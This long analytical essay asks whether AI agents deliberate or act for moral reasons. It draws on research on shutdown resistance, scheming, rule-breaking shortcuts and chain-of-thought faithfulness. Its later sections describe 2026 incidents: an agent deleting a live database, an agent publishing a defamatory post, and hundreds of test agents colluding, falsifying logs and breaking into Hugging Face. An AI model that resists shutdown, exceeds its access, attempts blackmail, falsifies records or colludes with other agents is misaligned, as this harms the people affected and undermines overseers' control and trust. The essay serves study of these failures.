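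Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that clear instructions will always work. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown without ending it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda got the same result when they tried Palisade's wording. The later paper on Palisade's test, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and finds that resistance varied widely between models and between wordings. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, even though operators normally put their most authoritative instructions there.

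Some readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that the result is less reassuring than it looks. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the agent off, so an agent with a task has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed that reason in one case but didn't remove it. This is a fair point about future risks, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda were asking whether the behaviour is evidence that models value their own survival, and in this case it mostly isn't.

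Blame depends less on motive than one might expect. A courier who runs someone over to deliver a parcel on time is no less guilty because he wasn't trying to survive. Likewise, if the survivor in the example deleted its rival only to finish its user's task, that motive explains the deletion but doesn't excuse it. A misunderstanding is a better excuse, because an agent that sincerely believed its rival was a prop in a puzzle is more like someone who fires a gun on a film set, believing it is loaded with blanks.

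Prompts can also influence a model by stressing its goal. Kahn reports that in March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier tests in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. They attributed the scheming to prompt language that emphasised how important the goal was, and without such language it almost vanished. Kahn is probably describing *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, which varied the prompt, the tools, the stakes and the amount of oversight in four realistic settings. Elstner's summary puts the baseline rate of scheming near zero, except for a rate of 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Text that the researchers wrote to encourage agency and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but text taken from real products rarely did.

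Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that this doesn't explain her team's results, because their prompts didn't stress the importance of the task or goal. That answers this particular objection, and it is also hard to see how stressing a task could make models fail to do it. But a prompt can nudge a model in other ways, and a file recording a trusting relationship with an agent that is about to be shut down is a fairly strong hint about how the scenario might continue.

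### When breaking the rules is useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such hints. They wrote seven ordinary office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent is short of money for computing and could take credits from another team without approval. This is roughly the study's closest parallel to taking a rival's electricity. In another, an agent whose machine is due to be switched off could interfere with the shutdown. They ran every task in eight versions on ten models, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

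The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Because the versions differ in one respect at a time, the comparisons between them are more interesting than the total:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
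| Rule made vague | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential language added to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless for the task | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Dramatic language had no effect. The models broke rules mainly when the shortcut was useful and nothing else worked. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from a survival instinct, and it counts against the idea that models break rules whenever a prompt sounds desperate. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the record, the model had tried the official route first and opened a document that set out the limits.

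In one pair of runs, two models were each still 500 credits short, and the official route was blocked. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

This behaviour responds to reasons in a limited sense, since it changes when a shortcut becomes useful or useless. But usefulness is a practical reason, and Fischer and Ravizza's test also requires some sensitivity to moral reasons. The versions of *Instrumental Choices* that come closest to testing this vary whether the shortcut is permitted and how clear the rule is. A model could respond to both out of obedience, and no version varies how badly the other team needs its credits.

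### An experiment that varies only moral reasons

The method of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues would work for testing moral reasons if the variations were changed. Researchers could run two copies of one model on a server with enough power for only one. The tested agent could delete the other copy, share the remaining time, or report the shortage to an operator and wait. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, an official way to report being blocked cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18, so an agent without that option may attack simply because it finds no alternative.

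The agent would gain the same amount of power from a deletion in every version. Nobody would order it to spare the rival or threaten it with a penalty. Only facts that bear on whether the deletion is wrong would change, and each would have a partner in similar words that removes the reason:

| Fact | Gives a reason to spare the rival | Removes that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | The rival's memory exists nowhere else | An identical copy is on another server |
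| People who rely on it | A clinic will use the rival's schedule tomorrow | The clinic whose schedule it holds closed last year |
| The owner's wishes | The owner hopes to go on using the rival | The owner has finished with the rival |
| Past conduct | The rival has never interfered with this agent | The rival has twice tried to delete this agent |

The partner versions guard against the problem that makes the "game" result so hard to interpret. Both versions in the second row mention a clinic, so a model that reacts only to medical words will spare the rival equally often in each. The researchers would also word every fact in many ways, some neutral and some alarming. If the attack rate rises or falls with the alarming wording even when nothing is at stake, the model is responding to tone.

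Such a test needs far more than six runs. Take the agent from the earlier calculation, whose attack rate falls from 73 to 62 percent when it learns of a bystander. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual threshold, researchers need approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.62 \times 0.38\,]}{(0.73 - 0.62)^2} \approx 280$$

runs of each version. They could divide these among, say, 20 wordings with 14 runs each. If the wordings differ a lot in their effect, they will need more wordings, because repeating one sentence 280 times shows only how the model responds to that sentence.

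Researchers learn very little from a model that never attacks in any version of the experiment, since it may be holding back for a moral reason or because its developers trained it never to delete anything. They could increase what the model gains from an attack until it sometimes attacks, and then see which facts make it attack less often. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, they could instead check whether a fact lowers the probability of the deletion command even when the agent still attacks.

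The model may also realize that it is in a moral test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. A dull office setting makes the test less obvious. Researchers can also compare runs in which the agent has reason to think somebody is watching with runs in which it doesn't, because an agent that spares its rival only when watched is probably responding to the observer.

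Hospitals and clinics are also risky examples because developers have surely trained models to be careful around them. Researchers should add cases that are unlikely to appear in any training set, such as a rival agent that holds the only recordings of a language with three speakers left. A person who understands why the clinic's schedule matters would see at once why the recordings do. If the model spares the rival in both cases, even at a disadvantage to itself, but deletes it when somebody has copied the recordings elsewhere, it is hard to explain the pattern unless the model recognises what other people would lose. If it spares the clinic's agent but deletes the one with the only recordings, it has probably learned a rule about clinics.

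## Whether a model's written reasoning explains what it does

Behavioural experiments can show which facts make an agent attack less often, but not whether the reasons it writes down influenced the attack. In the reasoning version of the example, the agent writes a few paragraphs about its rival and then orders the deletion. Writing the reasons first doesn't show that they caused the deletion, even though it makes the process look like deliberation.

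Suppose the agent writes that its rival is faulty and then deletes it. The sentence and the deletion could be connected in three ways:

1. The sentence helps to produce the deletion. It is part of the model's input when the model writes the command.
2. The sentence and the deletion have a common cause. The network registered the fault in a server log, and this made both of them likelier.
3. The sentence rationalises a deletion that was already settled. The network was set on getting the electricity, and a remark about faults is the kind of thing people write before such a command.

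Researchers call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output. Faithful reasoning need not influence the output. If a model cites a fault as its reason for a deletion, and the fault caused both the sentence and the deletion, the sentence is accurate even though removing it would have changed nothing. Reasoning can also influence an act while misdescribing what led to it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, includes a prompt with warnings against stating reasons that aren't the model's real ones and against leaving out something that made a difference.

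In principle, two interventions can tell the three possibilities apart:

| Connection | Rewrite the stated reason | Keep the text, but remove the same consideration from the network's state before the writing began |
|---|---|---|
| Text produces the act | Act changes | Act stays the same |
| Common cause | Act stays the same | Act changes |
| Rationalisation | Act stays the same | Act stays the same |

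Real cases may be mixtures, and most experiments carry out only one of the two interventions, or a rough version of it.

### Cutting and editing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether changing a model's written reasoning changed its answers. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

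For example, one question says that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in that reasoning. The model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2, so the written reasoning clearly had some effect on its answer.

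They scored each test from 0, if the intervention never changed the answer, towards 1, if it nearly always did. Four of the eight sets show the range:

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
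| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers mostly did not depend on its written reasoning when it could answer the question without any. Larger models, which can answer more questions directly, produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also injects errors into reasoning, likewise concludes that a task's difficulty influences how much the reasoning affects the answer. Nobody knows whether a decision to delete a rival depends on written reasoning as much as the algebra answers did or as little as the school science answers did.

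Cutting the text short can fail to show that a model used its written reasoning. Frankfurt's argument about the backup program helps to explain why: the model may reach an answer through that reasoning even though it would have reached the same answer without it. Replacing a reason is a better test than removing one, because the text then points to a different answer. This may be why inserting mistakes produced higher scores than cutting the text on all eight sets, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

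Editing a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning seem less influential than it is. If researchers insert a false statement and the model corrects it, the answer stays the same, but that is hardly evidence that the model ignores reasons.

Some steps in a piece of reasoning can also affect the answer more than others. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for the step after which further text has no effect on the answer. This was the fifth of six steps on school arithmetic problems and between the eleventh and the last of sixteen on one set of logic puzzles, so most of the text mattered but the closing lines often didn't. If the same holds for agents, the sentence just before a deletion command may be the least informative one, even though an investigator would naturally quote it.

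### Planting a hint

In another method, researchers supply the cause themselves. They ask a model a question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints swayed the models, but the models' explanations gave other reasons for the answers and didn't mention the hints.

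In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer, acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

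Those two models are now old. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low disclosure isn't a fixed feature of language models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' written reasoning but in only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though training that rewards short, tidy answers might also produce it.

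All these percentages are uncertain. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different cues and found that R1 described the cues' influence 59 percent of the time, rather than 39. Comparing models within that study is more reliable, and there the DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the influence only 7 percent of the time, compared with R1's 59.

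Written reasoning that hides a hint isn't necessarily a rationalisation, because the hint may have biased the reasoning, which may then have produced the answer. Suppose somebody plants a note on the server saying that most agents delete their rivals. The survivor never mentions the note, but reading it makes the survivor more likely to write that the rival is probably backed up. The survivor writes this and deletes the rival, whereas it would have offered to share if it hadn't written that sentence.

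*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning even when nothing is planted in the prompt to bias the model. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to support each answer. Unfaithful reasoning was less common in reasoning models but still occurred.

### Looking inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its outputs. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", many of which stand for recognisable concepts. For each prompt they studied, they mapped how the active features influence one another, then tested the map by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

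This let the researchers see a model rationalising. They asked it for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, a cosine it can't work out directly, and told it that somebody had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Internally, it had divided the suggested 4 by 5, but it presented the result as a step towards the answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the supposed calculation changed to fit. With no suggestion, the model claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and seemed to be guessing. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, it did take the square root of 64, and suggested answers didn't influence it. A reader couldn't have told from the three written answers alone which one described what the model had done.

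The model can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. It added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

The same methods show that models can select a later word before writing the words that lead to it. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word they chose at that point, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

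An agent could settle on a deletion in much the same way and then write towards it. *What's the Plan?* (2026) links planning to rationalisation, arguing that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must have represented that answer before it wrote the argument. The paper also finds that models with only a billion weights plan rhymes. Planning ahead therefore doesn't require a very capable model, and evidence that an agent planned its attack isn't evidence that it considered reasons for or against it.

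These tracing results were selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word a model can write, the method finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model likelier to write that word, now or later. The calculation rests on an average:

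$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how far a small change in the first shifts the second. Averaging over a thousand samples of text picks out what the network is generally ready to output, rather than what it is about to output in a particular case.

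Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without writing "spider". The researchers then replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the concept in that step changed the answer to match the new concept 70 percent of the time.

Other abilities didn't depend on these patterns. After the pattern for "Spanish" was replaced with the one for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like continuing the passage automatic, and compare tasks like naming the author to what people can consciously access. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

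They also suppressed the most active of these patterns all at once. This damaged the model's answers to maths problems much less when it could write out its working. That is some of the better evidence that a model can use its written reasoning to calculate, since the text seems to hold information that the network no longer could.

### When the choice is a moral one

Answering exam questions, doing sums and writing rhymes are very different from deciding whether to destroy something. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the worry that models' moral justifications may be fluent but not causally connected to their outputs. It scores the justifications on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development and suggests that models write in the style of the highest, "post-conventional" stage even when they appeal to different principles. We can't learn much about what produced a particular decision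 from a style that barely varies.

Gurnee and colleagues have more direct evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test in which an assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the patterns for "leverage", "threat" and "survival" were active, but so were those for "fake" and "fictional". The model did not blackmail the executive in any of the 180 runs, and in 71 percent of the runs it wrote that the situation was a test.

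The researchers then removed the patterns connected with fakery and testing. The model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So when the model reported suspecting a test, that suspicion did help to restrain it. The experiment can't show whether the suspicion worked through the written reasoning or in parallel with it, because the model wrote new reasoning in every run.

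This faithfulness is awkward for anyone hoping to find moral agency, since in those runs the model had held back partly because it suspected that nothing was at stake. In most of the other runs it still refused, and wrote that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. Those may have been its actual reasons, but nobody tested this by removing them.

A second experiment did remove moral concepts. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks with a question inviting reflection, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply in line with ethical principles from Anthropic's constitution. They never trained it on how to finish the tasks. Afterwards they put it in the role of an agent that had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report without inviting reflection. On a scale from 0 for open admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real, the training cut its average score from 0.25 to 0.07.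 When they suppressed 176 patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. The same suppression made no difference to the untrained model.

In this case, moral concepts affected what a model did although it wrote no moral reasoning. Arpaly's Huckleberry Finn also acts on a consideration that never appears in his deliberation. The comparison is limited, because an active pattern for "honest" might influence the model without any weighing of honesty against other considerations. Even so, an agent that attacks without writing anything may still have been influenced by considerations that an investigator who reads only the text would miss.

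### People misreport their reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often wrong about why they do things. In one study, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation work out plausible reasons, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing their own. Claude's explanation that it added by carrying the one fits that description fairly well.

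In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had preferred a face they hadn't chosen, and some praised features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

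Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found which of two outcomes it preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the other one. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases. When they started its reply with a factual mistake or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, it defended the error only 3 percent of the time. But the pattern for the word "BUT", in capitals, was strongly active just after the planted choice, so something in the network registered the conflict even though the reply didn't mention it.

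We still hold people responsible when they misreport their reasons. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her accent but sincerely says it was because she lacked experience. His explanation is false, but he has still wronged her, because he rejected her for her accent. He is to blame because he could have recognised that an accent is no reason to reject her, whether or not he noticed it influencing him.

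This argument doesn't apply directly to a language model. Years of the employer's conduct already give us good grounds to think he can respond to reasons, and one false explanation barely weakens them. With a language model, the explanation is often the main thing that made anyone suspect it of acting for reasons. If the explanation turns out to be false, the investigator has to go back to the model's behaviour and the inside of the network for evidence, because the attack could still have been more than a reflex.

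### What the attacker's reasons would have to do

The survivor might write that its rival was faulty when it actually attacked to get the power. The attack would still be very unlike a reflex if it varied with the amount of power available and stopped when the owner objected. Another agent might write, "My instructions say to delete any rival on sight, and this is a rival," which could be a faithful account of something close to a reflex.

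Deliberation requires that considerations for and against an act affect what the agent does, whether or not it writes them down. The faithfulness of its written reasoning is therefore the wrong test of whether it deliberated. Deliberation is also only a minimum requirement for moral agency, since a thief who weighs the value of a necklace against the risk of prison has deliberated without considering morality.

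Researchers could test whether an agent's written reasons affect what it does by pausing the agent after it has written them but before it issues a command. In one set of copies of the paused agent, they would change "an identical copy is on another server" to "its memory exists nowhere else". In a second set, they would make an equally long change that has no bearing on the rival's fate. They would also have to change the server's records to match, or an agent that checked them might rightly disregard the edit. If the first change makes attacks rarer and the second doesn't, what the agent wrote about the backup helped determine whether it attacked. Nobody has run this test on the messages that Masumori and Ikegami's agents wrote before killing for energy. It can't be run on an apology that an agent writes after deleting a database, because the apology comes too late to have caused the deletion.

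If editing the consideration in the written reasoning doesn't change what the agent does, the consideration may still have affected the action inside the network, so researchers would need to remove it there too. If that doesn't change the action either, and the same is true of every other consideration they try, the agent didn't deliberate, however thoughtful its written reasoning was. Its attack would then be at most an automatic action, like the trained agent's shot at a rival in Gathering.

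## Incidents of 2026 and who was held responsible

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS and, when somebody asked it why, wrote an explanation. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. With one command to Railway, the firm that stored PocketOS's data, it deleted the database and its recent backups in nine seconds.

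According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised how much that token allowed. The company eventually recovered its data. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the chatbot.

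### What a confession is evidence of

In its explanation, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given" and that it should have asked first and checked instead of guessing. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes this explanation as evidence that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong.

The agent's confession shows that it recognised its mistake afterwards, not that it knew about it at the time. It wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation and hadn't understood what it was doing. If that is true, it was careless, which is bad, but sending the command knowing it would destroy live data would have been much worse.

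When the model wrote its confession, its input presumably contained its rules, a record of what it had done and a request to explain itself. The confession shows that it could compare the record with the rules and identify the breaches. This is close to applying a principle to a clear case, one of the abilities Himma requires of a moral agent. But a fresh copy of the model that had never touched the database could probably have done this as well. Investigators could check by giving such a copy the same record, telling it that another agent was responsible, and asking which rules that agent had broken. If the copy listed the same breaches, then an outsider could have worked out everything in the confession.

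Police give more weight to a confession that includes something only the culprit could know. Here the most likely such detail is the stated motive, to fix the mismatch, but someone who had only read the record could have guessed it.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let $K$ mean that the agent registered the rule before it broke it, and $C$ that it wrote a confession afterwards. Then

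$$\frac{P(K \mid C)}{P(\text{not } K \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid K)}{P(C \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)}$$

If a model would write such a confession 95 percent of the time in either case, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the confession does not change the odds. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model may well confess to an unhappy user regardless of what happened inside it earlier.

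Railway's server logs could show that a valid token arrived with a command to delete the volume, and the agent's logs could show whether it opened the documentation first. Neither could show whether the agent would have stopped if it had read that the volume held live data, which would be the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to blame it. Crane blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a repeat, since a better design would have limited the damage whatever the agent was like.

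### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Two months earlier, another agent had done something that looked more like spite. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He rejected a small change that an account named MJ Rathbun had submitted to make the code faster. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

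Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib's maintainers want a human involved in every contribution of new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and describing it had taken him longer than doing it himself would have.

The public record on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, shows the submission, the rejection and the reply, but not who decided on the attack. Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have asked for the post, or told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the attack might have arisen from the agent's "soul document", a text file that sets the personality of agents built with OpenClaw, the software MJ Rathbun ran on. The standard version tells an agent to have opinions and be resourceful. The agent can also edit the file, so a human may not have written every line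 in it.

The operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said he hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. When the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". In one sentence he literally wrote that he told the agent what to say, but judging from the context, he probably left out a "not". His account may be unreliable, since he had good reason to play down his part.

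He also released the personality file. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the file described the agent in plain English as a "scientific programming god" that should have strong opinions and not back down, and that it contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The only real rule was not to be an asshole. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post went up.

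If the operator's account is accurate, no person chose the attack, but it suited the character described in the file. In Watson's terms, the attack may therefore be attributable to the agent, though it's doubtful whether a character that can be replaced in a minute by editing a file belongs to the agent in the way attributability requires. But the file left a good deal open, since an agent with strong opinions could have firmly defended its code without attacking the person who had rejected it.

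Shambaugh agrees with people who dismiss such agents as computers playing characters that the description is true, but he considers it irrelevant. He compares the agent to a burglar, whose victim doesn't care whether he is a career criminal or just trying out burglary. Shambaugh is right that the damage is the same either way. But people can blame either burglar because both are human beings who could have chosen not to break in, and it is disputed whether anything similar is true of MJ Rathbun.

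Shambaugh also thinks it makes little difference whether a person was behind the post, because anyone can now use agents to harass people at scale. That may be true for protecting maintainers, but whether a person was behind it matters a great deal for assigning blame. An operator who ordered the post deliberately attacked a stranger, whereas if this operator's account is true, he was careless. His carelessness was worse after the post appeared, since by then he knew what his agent might do.

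### Why a single incident says little about reasons

Someone who wants to know whether MJ Rathbun responded to reasons has to ask how its behaviour depended on them. For any reason $R$, such as the fact that Shambaugh was keeping the task for beginners, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_R = P(\text{attack} \mid R \text{ known}) - P(\text{attack} \mid R \text{ not known})$$

An incident provides one observation for one of these two terms and none for the other. That observation is weak evidence, because one attack in one trial is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any attack rate from 2.5 to 100 percent. The sample is also biased, because an agent that has its code rejected and moves on to another project doesn't make the news.

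Suppose Shambaugh had rejected the code because it contained a bug, rather than because a machine had written it. An agent moved by a sense of unfairness should then have had less to complain about, while one that was only following an instruction not to back down might have written much the same post. Rerunning the agent with a different reason for the rejection could distinguish these possibilities, but it would require the personality file as it stood at the time, everything the agent had read, and the same model. The operator had been switching between models from several companies, so without his records it would be hard to know which one to run.

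The PocketOS case has the same limitation, because nobody varied what the agent knew about the volume.

### Seven hundred agents and a false belief

The third incident produced far more evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

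The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice target by exploiting one specified weakness, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents were mistakenly given an impossible task. Some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a place where they could leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

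The records show fairly well which agent posted what and approximately when, but most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 of them, the agent had also falsified the record of one or more of its own commands, apparently to test the technique.

The agents' motives are inferred. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

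| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that would grade the test | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

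The agents took an interest in the grading program because they mistakenly believed the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer in the wrong way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but didn't submit them because of this belief. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed at once.

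This makes it very hard to describe the attack as a reflex. The agents' behaviour makes sense only if they acted on something they wrongly took to be true, and they would presumably have behaved differently otherwise. Dennett would call them intentional systems, as he does Deep Blue. This is still far from moral agency, since a chess program can also lose a game by wrongly predicting what its opponent will do.

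### Scruples that rarely changed anything

The transcripts also contain moral language, which is harder to interpret. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the other agents whether they objected to its emailing a researcher to request access to some data. One objected that the email would amount to manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea.

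Such cases were rare. More typically, an agent noted that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did.

An agent that sees a reason and acts against it resembles the thief in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, who knows he shouldn't steal. But the comparison holds only if the agent recognised the reason as a reason, and a model may write a sentence about scope at that point simply because such sentences are typical there. The few cases of restraint are also ambiguous. The agent that dropped its email might have understood why manipulating people is wrong, or it might have deferred to any objection. A controlled test could help distinguish these explanations by having the second agent object on moral grounds in some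 runs, on practical grounds in others, and without giving any grounds in the rest.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of the agent that stayed out of the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". This agent was probably a copy of the ones that attacked, because about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single experimental model. It may have acted differently because it had read something the others hadn't or had a different task. If the difference came only from random token sampling, it deserves no more credit than the others.

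It is hard to tell why at least one agent refused by comparing it with the 700 that attacked, because the agents differed in many ways at once, including when they arrived, what they had already read and how much time they had left. A better method is to rerun the refuser's text many times with one thing changed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the experimental model after the incident and closed it to research.

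Another weakness in their reading of the transcripts is that they relied on AI agents to search and summarise the text, which was far too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did most of the remaining 5 percent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

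Wijk and colleagues think the attack happened because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. In a controlled experiment that supports this explanation, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models took many more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports something similar from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. Some of the tasks had been set up so badly that agents couldn't complete them as intended. This suggests that the agents were sensitive to a practical reason, but it doesn't show whether any moral reason would have stopped them.

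### Copies that asked each other to make sacrifices

Some of the exchanges are surprisingly close to the main example, except that the agents shared a purpose. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the test for the agent that ran them, and agents recruited others to take the risk. One agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash it. The second agent agreed, and its transcript ends after it announced what it was about to do.

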